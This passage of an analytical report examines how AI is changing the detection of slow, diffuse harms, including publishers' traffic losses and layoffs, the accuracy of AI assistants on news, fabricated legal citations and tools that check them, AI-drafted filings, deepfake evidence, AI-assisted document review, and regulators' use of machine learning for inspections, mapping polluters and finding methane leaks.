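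The periods differ, but both figures can be right, because search supplies only part of a site's traffic. Suppose a site gets a fifth of its page views from search and loses 40 per cent of those. Its total page views fall by only 8 per cent, and search supplies about 13 per cent of what remains. The actual share in North America was 12 per cent by autumn 2026, as Southern (2026) reports in *Search Share Fell To 12% For North American Publishers*. The number of individual visitors may fall much further than page views, since people who arrive from a search often read one page and leave, while regular readers open many. Each of these occasional visitors brings in little advertising money, but some would have become subscribers.

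Google referrals fell by 60 per cent for small publishers, 47 per cent for medium ones and 22 per cent for large ones, according to an earlier Chartbeat report covered by 9to5Google. Chatbots supplied less than 1 per cent of page views, far too few to replace the loss. American visits to the top news sites fell by 30 per cent between November 2024 and August 2026, according to Flynn and Fischer's *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (2026). This comparison exaggerates the decline because there was a presidential election in November 2024.

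Publishers have tried to block AI companies, with poor results. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) found that about three quarters of the top publishers had told AI companies' programs not to copy their pages. Visits to these publishers' sites fell by about 7 per cent within six weeks, compared with publishers that had not yet blocked the programs or never did, perhaps because chatbots stopped mentioning them. The paper also found that visits from search held steady until Google introduced AI Overviews in May 2024, then declined. Google changed how it ranks pages that August, so the overviews may not have caused all of the decline.

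### Business Insider and McClatchy

In December 2026 the news site Business Insider cut about a quarter of its staff in its third round of layoffs that year. A spokesperson said the newsroom lost a smaller share of its jobs than other departments, but gave no numbers (Katz, *Business Insider Hit With 3rd Round of Layoffs This Year*, 2026). In a memo, the chief executive, Christian Baesler, explained that search and social media had become less reliable sources of traffic and that "AI answers more and more questions directly" (Roush, *Business Insider layoffs*, 2026).

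The decline started earlier than that explanation suggests. Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55 per cent between April 2022 and April 2025, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*, and AI Overviews did not exist for the first two of those years. The company had also cut 21 per cent of its staff in May 2025. Stanciuc's (2026) *Business Insider to cut 25% of staff* notes that 70 per cent of the company's business was sensitive to changes in traffic at that time.

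Baesler's memo lists original reporting among the things that keep their value when AI can answer simple questions. The company plans to launch a more expensive subscription in early 2027, with scoops about technology, media and finance. It already publishes newsletters on hedge funds and venture capital. This may well pay for good reporting, but readers who will pay for news about hedge funds are less likely to pay for an investigation of other people's drinking water.

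McClatchy owns 29 daily newspapers in 14 American states, including the Miami Herald. In September 2026 it laid off more than 90 journalists, and some of its papers lost as much as 30 per cent of their staff, according to Patton's *McClatchy Guts Newsrooms Nationwide Months After Controversial Push to AI* (2026). Two months later, executives told employees that the company's local journalism was no longer a viable business, according to an audio recording described in Keierleber's *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI* (2026). Over the previous year, the number of individual visitors to its sites had fallen by 39 per cent and the number of paying digital subscribers by 17 per cent.

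The executives plan to use AI agents throughout the company. They are also launching websites about true crime, camping, the Southern coast and college sports, with AI-generated articles and sponsored content. TheWrap's *McClatchy Journalists Revolt Against AI* reports that McClatchy's papers already had an AI tool that turns reporters' finished stories into new versions. The tool can increase the number of articles without adding new facts. Kristine Sherred, a reporter at one of the papers and a union leader, said journalists left the November meeting with the impression "that it wasn't about news".

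An anonymous person close to the decision told The New York Times that McClatchy's September layoffs were not about AI and reflected "business performance in some areas". That may be true in that McClatchy did not replace the reporters with software. Before the layoffs, the company said it had 35 more reporting positions than a year earlier, according to What's New in Publishing's *How AI Is Being Used to Paper Over a Local News Crisis*. But AI could have contributed to the poor performance by keeping readers away. The loss of subscribers is harder to blame on search engines, and may partly reflect earlier cuts that gave people less to subscribe for.

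### Cuts that began before AI

McClatchy was in trouble long before AI-generated answers. One of its papers, the Sacramento Bee, laid off a dozen reporters from its news, arts and sports desks in May 2017, according to Comstock's, a local business magazine. The company filed for bankruptcy around the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, and the hedge fund Chatham Asset Management bought it in 2020. McClatchy still has heavy debts. In *The Scapegoat* (Smith, 2026), the technology writer Ernie Smith uses it as his example of a company whose managers are making the changes that people attribute to AI.

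National totals also show no sudden rise in layoffs when Google introduced AI Overviews. Press Gazette counted about 6,000 journalism job cuts in Britain and the United States in 2023, before the overviews arrived, then at least 3,875 in 2024 and at least 3,434 in 2025 (Tobitt, 2026, *Journalism job cuts in 2026 tracked*). But a shrinking industry has fewer jobs left to cut, and 2026 has brought large new reductions. The Washington Post proposed cutting a third of its staff, and the Associated Press lost 60 editorial employees.

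AI answers have probably sped up an existing decline, though nobody has measured how many of the job losses among reporters they caused. For detecting harms, the cause of the cuts matters less than which work disappears. Heese and colleagues found that violations at local factories rose after newspapers closed, and a paper that survives with a third fewer reporters may also deter less misconduct.

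Skill with AI has not protected newsrooms from job cuts or closure. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, which used AI to filter 100,000 disciplinary documents in 2016, announced in early 2026 that it would cut about 50 jobs, or 15 per cent of its staff. BuzzFeed News had trained a program to find government surveillance planes by their circular flight paths, but its owner closed the newsroom in 2023.

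### What readers learn from AI assistants

People who get their news from AI instead of news sites rely on the AI to repeat it correctly. The largest international test of this was *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, which the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published in October 2025. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged about 3,000 answers to questions about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, appeared in 31 per cent, and major inaccuracies, including outdated information, in 20 per cent. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing.

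The judges worked for organisations that compete with AI companies for audiences, so they may have been strict. The answers also date from mid-2025, and all four assistants have used better models since. A newer model is less likely to make a factual mistake, but it may still fail to credit the newspaper that did the work. Readers click on a cited source in only 1 per cent of visits to pages with an overview, so few would notice a wrong attribution.

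An AI answer about a slow harm can match its sources and still mislead. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) explains that Google's overviews summarise existing web pages. If nobody has reported on a chemical plant, its owner may have written most of the pages about it, and a faithful summary will repeat the owner's account. If Parkersburg residents had been able to ask an AI assistant about their tap water in 1995, they would have learned nothing about C8, because the evidence was in DuPont's files.

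Once a harm is public, AI answers may spread the news better than newspapers did. A resident who never read about the C8 Science Panel could ask an AI whether the local water had ever been contaminated and get the panel's findings in seconds, in any major language. So AI may help publicise harms while making it harder to pay the people who notice them.

### Who pays for original reporting?

Publishers hoped to fund some reporting with the money AI saved on their other work. In a Reuters Institute survey summarised by the University of Oxford, 67 per cent of media managers said they had not yet cut any jobs because of AI. Most newsrooms therefore had little savings from AI to spend on investigations.

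AI companies could instead pay publishers for the right to use their work. No more than 20 per cent of the managers expected substantial income from this in 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2025 that Amazon would pay The New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year, about 1 per cent of the newspaper's revenue. Small publishers have lost the most traffic but, as Agarwal and Sen point out, have much less bargaining power. A newspaper that depended on such payments would also have a conflict of interest when it covered AI companies. Publishers could also use the money for purposes other than investigation, such as repaying debt.

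Subscriptions keep a newspaper independent of any single payer, and they provide most of the Times's revenue. They work less well where there are fewer potential subscribers, as McClatchy's figures suggest. They also have a problem unrelated to AI, which is that when a newspaper exposes a danger, people who have never bought a copy benefit too, and the newspaper can't charge them. In *Democracy's Detectives* (2016), the economist James Hamilton examined a series on North Carolina's failing probation system in the Raleigh News & Observer, another McClatchy paper. He estimated that the series cost about $200,000 to produce and brought benefits worth more than $60 million in its first year, largely because people on probation committed fewer murders after the state made reforms.

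Donors sometimes pay for reporting on slow, diffuse harms, which can take a reporter months or years to establish. In 2024 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica and The New Yorker published Sharon Lerner's investigation of the chemical company 3M. It described how a 3M chemist found PFOS, a relative of PFOA, in the blood of the general public in the 1990s, and how her managers persuaded her that it was harmless. The story depended on the chemist agreeing to talk. ProPublica could afford the work because its income does not depend on clicks.

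It is less clear that donations can replace what local papers have lost. In 2019 McClatchy set up a donor-funded team at the Fresno Bee to report on education, and it planned as many as ten such projects at its papers in 2020 (Nieman Lab, 2019). Whatever those projects achieved, they did not make the company's local journalism a viable business. Donors also choose subjects, and may favour education or crime over a harm that nobody has noticed. They may also have investments or friends in the industry causing the harm.

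Governments can fund reporting on a larger scale, but they can also withdraw the money. In July 2025, the US Congress withdrew $1.1 billion it had already approved for public broadcasting. The BBC, which depends mainly on a compulsory licence fee, plans to cut about 2,000 jobs, or roughly one in ten. Canada has tried to make technology companies pay for news without letting them choose the recipients. Under a 2023 law, Google agreed to contribute 100 million Canadian dollars a year to news organisations, while Meta avoided paying by blocking news on Facebook and Instagram. An independent body divides Google's money largely by the hours each organisation's journalists work, which rewards publishers for employing reporters, whether those reporters do investigations or routine work.

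## Does AI help courts establish facts or get in their way?

A court can order a company to hand over files that no newspaper could obtain, and must then decide what they prove. Courts in the United States, Britain and other common-law countries leave most of the work of gathering evidence to the opposing sides and expect each to expose the other's mistakes. AI is now used at every stage of this process.

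| Stage | Main protection against error | Where AI enters |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints and written arguments | The opponent and the judge check the law that each side cites | Lawyers and people without lawyers use it to draft |
| Discovery | Each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath | Lawyers use it to search and sort documents |
| Evidence | The judge excludes unreliable material, and opponents cross-examine witnesses | Parties offer AI-drafted statements, AI analysis or forgeries |
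| Judgment | The judge gives reasons that a higher court can review | Judges and their staff use it for research and drafting |

These protections take time and money, and many courts are short of both. Speakers at a Stanford conference in April 2026 described judges with more than 100 cases on some mornings and said three quarters of litigants had no lawyer (Saxena, 2026, *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge*).

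### Citations to cases that do not exist

In 2023 two New York lawyers for a man suing the airline Avianca over an injury filed a brief that cited at least six court decisions ChatGPT had made up. They blamed their research subscription, which gave them limited access to federal cases. When the judge and the airline's lawyers questioned the decisions, the two men stood by them and submitted copies, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

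A *fabricated citation* is an AI-generated reference to a case, law or paper that does not exist. The Avianca case is one of the early entries in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by the French legal researcher Damien Charlotin. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that by late November 2026 he had found 2,334 cases involving fabricated citations or other invented material. About a year earlier the total was 712, according to Stanford CIS's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*.

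Hicks (2026) writes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. The balance is similar in a smaller British collection, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, where the barrister Matthew Lee (2026) provisionally classed 64 per cent of entries as involving people without lawyers, 18 per cent as involving lawyers, and the rest as mixed or unclear.

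Well-funded defendants make these mistakes too. Lawyers for the insurer State Farm admitted that AI had generated fake cases in their filings against a former Los Angeles homeowner, whose own lawyers had found them (LAist, *State Farm defense lawyers admit AI generated fake cases in LA lawsuit*, 2026). The judge ordered a State Farm attorney to pay $999.99, one cent below the amount at which California law requires a notice to the State Bar (Law360, *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations*). Other courts have been harsher. In March 2026 a federal court ordered a lawyer in Oregon to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs, possibly a record, according to OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026).

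Government bodies have made such errors too. According to the law firm Jenner & Block, California's Supreme Court recommended appointing a referee in a case that raised the question of whether a district attorney had relied on AI hallucinations. In another case, a lawsuit led a federal judge to detect that the US health department had based its teenage pregnancy policy on citations that do not exist. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) observes that these citations appeared exactly where the law required evidence.

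### What the count leaves out

Charlotin counts a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, with a few exceptions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The database omits fabricated citations that nobody noticed and those that a lawyer withdrew before the judge wrote about them. The total depends on both how much AI gets wrong and how carefully opponents and judges check.

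Checking is probably weakest in the busiest courts. In a Georgia divorce case, a trial judge adopted an order that one side's lawyer had drafted, including its fabricated citations. Ars Technica's *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says* quotes an expert who expects more such cases because judges with heavy workloads often ask lawyers to write proposed orders. If the other side has no lawyer, there may be nobody to object to the errors.

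The database also can't give an error rate. On 10 October 2026 it listed 1,492 American cases, according to the legal software company Vaquill. State courts alone received 12.5 million civil cases in 2023, according to Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts*. Comparing the two figures exaggerates how rare the known errors are, because a great many of those 12.5 million cases ended without anyone filing a legal argument that cited earlier decisions. Charlotin himself thinks there are not many cases, "all things considered".

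His quarterly count fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. He attributes the fall mostly to better AI. Some of it may not be real, because he will probably find more decisions from recent months. The mistakes may also be changing. Calvert (2026) notes in *A Ceaseless Struggle* that the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, said in February 2026 that the mistakes are now often false quotations or false statements of law. These are harder to spot because the cited case exists.

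ChatGPT's citations did not improve steadily, however. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 drafting tasks to eight generations of its default model. About 25 per cent of the citations from early versions were fabricated or attached to the wrong case. This share fell to 1.23 per cent in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57 per cent with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones. The experiment ended before the 2026 models came out, so it does not contradict Charlotin's explanation.

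### Software that checks citations

A fabricated citation is easy to expose if you can look it up. The Free Law Project, an American non-profit, runs a free database called CourtListener, where anyone can paste in a citation to see whether the case exists. Developers can check a whole brief at once against more than 18 million citations. The project also lets people connect the database to an AI assistant, which can then look up cases while drafting.

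Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* distinguishes five kinds of citation error. Looking up the citation catches only two: a case that does not exist and a citation that belongs to a different case. Someone has to read the decision to catch a wrong page number, an altered quotation or a misstated ruling. Liu and colleagues tested whether AI could do that by planting errors in excerpts from real briefs written before 2022 and giving AI agents access to legal databases and the web.

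Half of the legal-brief excerpts in the test contained planted errors. GPT-5 found 84 per cent of the errors, but only 41 per cent of its alerts were correct. Claude Code, running Anthropic's Opus 4.8 model, found 63 per cent of the errors, and 76 per cent of its alerts were correct. Ordinary briefs contain fewer errors, so a larger share of the alerts would be false, just as most alerts from a search of health surveys are. But the agents also found more than ten citation mistakes that lawyers had made in the original briefs.

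Some failures had more to do with access to case law than with the AI. American court decisions are public, but the federal records system charges by the page, free databases have gaps, and official page numbers often appear only in commercial products. GPT-5 caught 95 per cent of the altered quotations but only 53 per cent of the wrong page numbers. One weaker model wrongly flagged two thirds of the 132 genuine citations in the test that could not be found on CourtListener. Canada has a free database that covers all its courts, with nearly complete records since 2001. A Canadian tribunal could therefore say that checking a case took "a simple search", which an American court could not fairly say to someone without a subscription.

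None of this software can assess whether an argument is good. Hicks describes tests in which even the strongest AI models sometimes conceded points that the client could have contested, or dropped strong arguments made in earlier filings. A person without a lawyer is unlikely to notice either problem.

### AI in judges' chambers

Saxena reports that over 60 per cent of federal judges have used AI at least once. According to TechNewsWorld, more than 300 have adopted orders or rules about its use in filings, and two federal judges withdrew AI-assisted opinions after lawyers found invented citations in them. An error in a ruling can spread further than one in a brief, because later courts may follow the ruling. The legal database Lexis is introducing a notice on decisions that discuss "unverifiable citations", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

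Those two errors came to light because the opinions were public and somebody checked them. Checking how AI influenced a judge's reading of the evidence is much harder. Some California judges are testing an AI clerk without telling the parties whether it is being used in their case, according to Route Fifty's *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026). If an AI summary of 400 pages of testimony leaves out the one awkward answer, the judge may write a well-reasoned judgment based on the wrong facts, and the losing side will not know why.

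It would help if judges disclosed how they use AI. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (Corbo, 2026) recounts how Judge Kevin Newsom, of a federal appeals court, asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in an insurance dispute and published both his question and the reply, which allowed others to object. In The Verge's *All rise for JudgeGPT* (2026), Stanford law professor Daniel Ho says it is a mistake to treat a chatbot as "a lookup engine for American English", because companies train and tune them to produce a certain kind of answer. The European Union's AI Act classes systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law as high-risk, and states that a person must make the final decision.

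### How much of the paperwork is AI-written?

Fabricated citations reveal only careless users of AI. To estimate how many people use AI to draft lawsuits, Stanford researchers collected complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit, from four state courts, including those of Santa Clara and San Francisco counties in California. They describe the work in Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*. The study left out debt collection cases, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*. *Detection Objection*, the resulting paper, found that signs of AI drafting rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third of the Santa Clara complaints examined from 2026. Among Santa Clara complaints by people without lawyers, the share with signs of AI rose from 19 per cent in 2024 to 72 per cent in 2026, according to Cedar News' *More people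 use AI in court filings, new research from Stanford shows* (2026).

Such figures depend heavily on the detector and its settings. The researchers found that one detector flagged from 10 to 98 per cent of the same 2026 complaints, depending on how it was set. Legal writing uses a narrow vocabulary and many stock phrases, which give a detector fewer clues to whether a person or an AI wrote the text, and detector companies may not have trained their products on legal documents.

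To choose between such answers, the researchers needed filings whose origin they knew. They took filings from Charlotin's database, where invented cases show that AI was used, and added controls to make a benchmark called PhantomDocket. Their calibration method, ScoreMix, estimates the share of new filings that look more like the known AI filings than like filings from before ChatGPT.

A simplified example with made-up numbers shows why this kind of calibration works. Suppose that, on a strict setting, a detector flags 5 per cent of the old filings, 80 per cent of the known AI filings and 35 per cent of this year's. If AI wrote 40 of every 100 filings this year, the detector would flag 32 of those 40 and 3 of the other 60, which adds up to the 35 per cent observed. On a looser setting, the detector might flag 20 per cent of the old filings, 95 per cent of the known AI filings and 50 per cent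 of this year's. The share flagged this year rises from 35 to 50 per cent, but the same calculation still puts AI's share at 40 per cent.

The method assumes that other AI-assisted filings look like the ones with invented cases. People who check their citations probably also rewrite more of the text, so the calibrated detector would miss some of their filings. This is one reason to agree with the researchers that their estimates are conservative. The estimates could be too high, though, if people who read a lot of AI text have started to write like it.

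Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found a lower figure in federal courts. They ran 1,600 complaints through the commercial AI-text detector Pangram, which flagged 1 per cent of those from 2023 and 18 per cent of those from early 2026. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that detectors often wrongly flag writing by non-native English speakers and miss paraphrased AI text. The first objection seems weak here, because Pangram flagged only one of about 800 complaints from before ChatGPT. The second is stronger, and suggests that 18 per cent is too low.

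### Help for people without lawyers

Leaving out prisoners' cases, people representing themselves brought around 11 per cent of federal civil cases for about twenty years, then 16.8 per cent in the 2025 financial year. Shah and Levy report 41,490 such cases that year, against an average of 23,210 before 2023. They can't prove that AI caused the rise, because everyone got access to chatbots at the same time, so there is no comparison group. But the rise came almost entirely from people bringing cases rather than defending them, and it was largest in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where writing the complaint is much of the work. The number of cases brought by lawyers did not fall, so most of these people probably would not have hired a lawyer.

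Courts now have more to read. By mid-2025, self-represented cases averaged 23.3 docket entries (filings, orders and so on) in their first 180 days, up from 16.9 before AI. Because the number of cases also rose, total entries per court increased by 158 per cent. But *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (2026) reports that the judge Maritza Braswell and many of her colleagues find AI-assisted cases easier to rule on. A clear complaint with a few wrong citations may well take less effort than forty handwritten pages.

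It is less clear that AI helps people win. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) compared federal complaints filed by people without lawyers that had the marks of AI writing with similar ones that did not. The AI-flagged complaints cited more law, about 6 references per thousand words compared with 4.4. Yet judges dismissed 61.1 per cent of them, compared with 53.6 per cent of the others. Plaintiffs won 6.4 per cent of the flagged cases that reached a clear judgment and 8.4 per cent of the others, but only 47 flagged cases got that far, too few for the difference to mean much.

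This does not show that AI made anyone's case worse, because AI may now help people with weak claims file when they once would have given up before writing anything. Cohen-Sasson calls this access to drafting, as distinct from access to a remedy. He adds that if many more people file and the success rate holds steady, more people will win.

For slow harms, his most important finding may be how early the cases end. Nearly 48 per cent of the AI-flagged complaints ended before the defendant had formally answered, compared with 39 per cent of the others. A case that ends that early will rarely have forced a company to open its files. Shah and Levy also say self-representation has hardly increased in areas including product liability. Cohen-Sasson does find a rise of 5.2 percentage points across all injury cases, but many of those cases will be about falls and car crashes. Someone who blames a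 chemical for a cancer needs expert testimony, which a chatbot can't give.

But even failed complaints leave a public record. The Boston Globe's reporters found a pattern of abuse by counting lawsuits against individual priests. If fifty people near one factory each used AI to write a complaint about the same illness, a reporter or lawyer searching the court's files could notice the cluster, even if the cases failed. The same search would turn up complaints that a chatbot had encouraged without good reason.

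### Forged evidence and real evidence called forged

Invented facts are more dangerous than fabricated citations for a court that must find out what happened, because anyone with access can look up the law. According to the Daily Journal, a California legal newspaper, self-represented people in family and eviction cases routinely file AI-drafted declarations with fictitious financial records. In 2025 a judge in Alameda County, California, threw out a housing case because the plaintiffs had submitted a deepfake, an AI-made video of a supposed witness.

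Official records offer less protection than they used to. CivAI's *AI-Generated Evidence is a Threat to Public Trust in the Courts* reports that Judge Erica Yew of Santa Clara County has worried about someone using AI to create a false vehicle title. If a government office accepted such a document, the office's certified copy would seem indisputable.

Forgery also gives people a reason to deny genuine evidence. CivAI says that defence lawyers have begun to use "the deepfake defense", dismissing real recordings as fakes. For slow harms, I expect this tactic to be most effective against leaked documents. When the Brown & Williamson tobacco files reached Congress, the company complained that someone had stolen them, which more or less conceded that they were real. Today a company could say that AI had written such files. Discovery is a good answer to this because the documents come from the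 company's own computers, with records of who created them and when, and its employees have to answer questions about them under oath.

Witness statements raise a different problem, because they are supposed to record the witness's own memory. A person who lived near a plant thirty years ago may remember little more than a smell, and an AI system asked to write this up can produce a fluent account with details the person never mentioned. Since February 2025, New South Wales has banned the use of generative AI to write the content of affidavits and witness statements. AI can also introduce errors into expert evidence. Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies misinformation, gave a federal court in Minnesota a declaration about deepfakes that cited two nonexistent papers, using references generated by GPT-4o. The opposing side noticed, and the judge excluded the declaration.

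### Proposed rules for machine-made evidence

In American federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires expert witnesses to base their opinions on enough facts and to apply reliable methods to them reliably. The rule was written for people, so a party might try to avoid it by submitting an AI system's conclusions with no expert to defend them. In August 2025 the federal judiciary published a draft Rule 707 to close that gap. It would apply the same test to machine-generated evidence that would count as expert opinion if a human witness gave it, with an exception for simple scientific instruments. Public comment ended in February 2026, and on the usual timetable the rule could not take effect before December 2027.

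Suppose residents offered an AI analysis of medical records that linked a local chemical to kidney disease. Under the draft rule, they would have to show that its comparison group was sound and that it had not tried hundreds of diseases until one showed a link. The requirement would keep out the formulaic studies that researchers now mass-produce from health surveys. It could also keep out a good analysis if the residents could not afford to hire someone to explain it.

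The committee behind draft Rule 707, which does not cover forgeries, has kept a separate draft on deepfakes in reserve. Under that draft, a party who calls something a deepfake would first have to produce enough evidence for a court to find that AI had fabricated it. Only then would the other side have to show that it was more likely genuine than not. So a company could not cast doubt on a real memo merely by pointing out that AI can write memos.

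### Searching a company's files

AI can help fact-finding most in discovery, where a large case may involve millions of documents. Lawyers long relied on keyword searches and overestimated how well they worked. In 1985 David Blair and M. E. Maron tested a search system that held about 40,000 documents from a corporate lawsuit. The lawyers using it believed they had found at least 75 per cent of the relevant documents, but they had found only about 20 per cent.

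The main alternative, technology-assisted review, works like the filter the Atlanta reporters used on doctors' disciplinary records. Here a lawyer marks the examples and corrects the program's ranking. Newer systems built on large language models can start from a written description of what the lawyer wants.

The best-known measurement is from 2011, when Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack compared five technology-assisted reviews with reviews in which people read every document. The assisted reviews found 77 per cent of the relevant documents on average and the people found 59 per cent, although that difference could be due to chance. The difference in false alarms was much clearer, as about 85 per cent of the documents selected in the assisted reviews were relevant, compared with 32 per cent of those selected by people. Cormack had worked on one of the winning systems. The comparison also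 used some of the best performers in a research contest, so a typical law firm may have done worse, though today's AI is much more capable.

In the assisted reviews, people read 1.9 per cent of the documents. At a minute each, one person working full-time would need about eight years to read a million documents, but about eight weeks to read 19,000 of them. That difference could make such a case possible for a firm with three lawyers.

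The program can still miss the most important documents. If a million documents include 10,000 relevant ones, a review that finds 77 per cent of them misses 2,300. A program trained on memos about water tests may rank a pregnancy questionnaire low, and DuPont's files on PFOA contained both. A random check of a few thousand rejected documents will probably not find a single memo that would decide the case.

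### Who gains from cheaper review?

In American lawsuits, the side that holds the documents normally pays to search them. A 2012 RAND Corporation study found that lawyers' review made up about 73 per cent of the cost of producing electronic documents. Defendants cite that cost when they resist requests, since a judge can refuse a request whose burden outweighs its likely benefit. As review gets cheaper, this objection gets weaker, and injured people should be able to obtain more documents. A company that hands over two million pages also can no longer count on an injured person's small law firm being unable to read them.

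AI also helps the defendant, which can find its own worst documents in the first week and offer to settle, on condition of secrecy, before the other side has seen them. The defendant also usually chooses how to search its files. In *Hyles v. New York City* (2016), a federal judge thought technology-assisted review would work better than the keywords the city preferred, but refused to make the city use it. The choice matters because if a company's search misses a memo, the other side never receives it and may never learn that it exists. The injured person's lawyers can search again with a better system, but only through the files they were given.

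Cheaper document review probably helps injured people who already have a lawyer and a judge willing to enforce discovery more than it helps defendants, who could always afford to read their own files. It does little for injured people who lack either, and it does not pay for the science. The study of PFOA in West Virginia needed data from nearly 70,000 people, which DuPont's memos could not have supplied.

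Judges could reduce the defendant's advantage by requiring it to disclose how it searched and to let the other side inspect a sample of the documents the program rejected. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), the first reported American decision to approve technology-assisted review, the defendant agreed to show the plaintiffs the non-privileged documents it used to train the program, including those marked irrelevant, so they could see what the company's lawyers were training it to reject.

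## Can regulators use AI to see harms they used to miss?

Unlike a court, which has to wait until somebody sues, a regulator can send an inspector before anyone falls ill, but it never has enough inspectors. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the states oversee more than 300,000 facilities under the Clean Water Act and can inspect fewer than one in ten of them in a year, according to Stanford News' *Stanford students deploy machine learning to aid environmental monitoring*. Some polluters do not appear on any official list, and no agency has the staff to study every satellite image of an oilfield or every report of a drug's side effects. AI is good at sorting through such images and reports, and regulators' use of it is the best evidence that AI can widen the range of harms watchdogs detect.

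### Choosing which sites to inspect

A program that ranks sites by risk learns from past inspections. For each inspection, it receives the result and what the agency knew beforehand, such as the type of business, its location and any earlier violations. It finds which combinations of these facts tended to precede a failed inspection, then estimates each site's chance of failing the next one. Inspectors visit the sites with the highest estimates. Suppose 100 of a region's 1,000 plants are breaking the rules and the agency can visit 100 plants. If it chooses at random, it will catch about ten violators. If a third of the 100 top-ranked plants are breaking the rules, it will catch about 33 by visiting those instead.

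Hino, Benami and Brooks (2018), in *Machine Learning for Environmental Monitoring*, built models of this kind for water-pollution inspections. They estimated that inspectors who followed the models could detect more than seven times as many violations as under current practice. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, describes the gain from the same research as a doubling. The difference may depend on how freely an agency can move its inspectors, since a state that must visit certain plants on a fixed schedule has fewer visits to redirect. Doubling is the safer figure to quote, but even that comes from a simulation, because nobody inspected the plants that the models would have chosen.

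The EPA has since tested the idea on sites that handle hazardous waste. Officials were not convinced by a model from the E&E Lab, a research group at the University of Chicago, so the lab proposed comparing the model's choice of inspections with the agency's usual practice. Using the model increased the number of serious violators found by 82 per cent, at no extra cost. The lab was evaluating its own model, but the results come from real inspections, and the lab says they persuaded the EPA to use the approach nationwide.

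Such models learn only from places that inspectors have visited. If inspectors seldom visited small metal-plating shops, the model has few examples of a bad one and may rank them all as low risk. Inspectors then keep away and never collect the results that would correct the model. Companies could also work out what earns a low ranking and take less care to comply. An agency can limit both problems by choosing some of its inspections at random, though it will catch fewer offenders that year.

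The choice of what to predict can also affect which communities get inspected. Benami, Whitaker and colleagues showed in *The Distributive Effects of Risk Prediction in Environmental Compliance* that design decisions in such models can create or reduce unequal treatment of communities. For instance, a model that counts every late form as a violation may send inspectors to different neighbourhoods than one that counts only large discharges.

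A bigger limit for slow harms is that a risk model, like the fraud databases, covers only breaches of existing rules. Better targeting helps a regulator enforce rules against dangers it already knows about, but inspection records from the 1980s probably could not have taught a model to look for PFOA in West Virginia's drinking water.

### Polluters missing from the register

Ranking does not help with a site the agency has never heard of. Large livestock farms produce enough manure to pollute rivers and wells, yet the US Government Accountability Office found that no federal agency had reliable information on how many there were or where they were. In 2019 Cassandra Handan-Nader and Daniel Ho of Stanford tried to find them by retraining an existing image-recognition model on aerial photographs of North Carolina, using farms that environmental groups had already located by hand. The model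 found 15 per cent more poultry farms than the manual search had. Handan-Nader and Ho estimated that an agency could locate 95 per cent of large farms with less than a tenth of the effort of a manual census.

Jihyeon Lee, Nina Brooks and colleagues did something similar in 2021 for brick kilns in Bangladesh, which are a major source of smoke and mostly run by small, informal businesses. Their model was 94.2 per cent accurate, and 88.7 per cent of the places it identified as kilns were kilns. Of the kilns they mapped, 77 per cent were within a kilometre of a school, which the law forbids. They also found errors in the government's records of kiln locations.

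These projects worked because long poultry sheds and oval kilns are easy to recognise from above, but a plant that leaks PFOA into a river looks much like one that does not. A map of kilns shows researchers where to put the monitors, but it does not measure what the children in the schools breathe.

### Finding methane from space

Climate change is a very diffuse harm, and methane causes roughly a third of today's warming. The largest 10 per cent of oil and gas facilities produce about 40 per cent of the industry's methane, so it is worth searching for individual large leaks. Methane is invisible but absorbs certain infrared wavelengths, so a plume slightly darkens a satellite image taken at those wavelengths. Through its Methane Alert and Response System (MARS), the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) looks for these plumes and tells governments and companies about them.

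One of the system's AI models uses free images that cover the whole planet every two days. Mateo-Garcia, Allen and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Artificial intelligence for methane detection*. They trained it on images that experts had labelled by hand, spending up to five minutes on each. The model compares a new image with the most similar cloud-free one from the previous three months, accounts for the wind, and estimates the probability that each pixel shows methane.

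Mateo-Garcia and colleagues tested the model on 43,529 images from 2024, of which about 4 per cent showed a plume. They also tested an older method that flags any pixel above a fixed threshold. Applied to those images, their published rates imply roughly these numbers:

| Method | Plumes found | Plumes missed | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older threshold method | 1,430 | 380 | 28,800 | 5% |
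| AI model, usual setting | 1,430 | 380 | 3,340 | 30% |
| AI model, strict setting | 1,050 | 760 | 420 | 72% |

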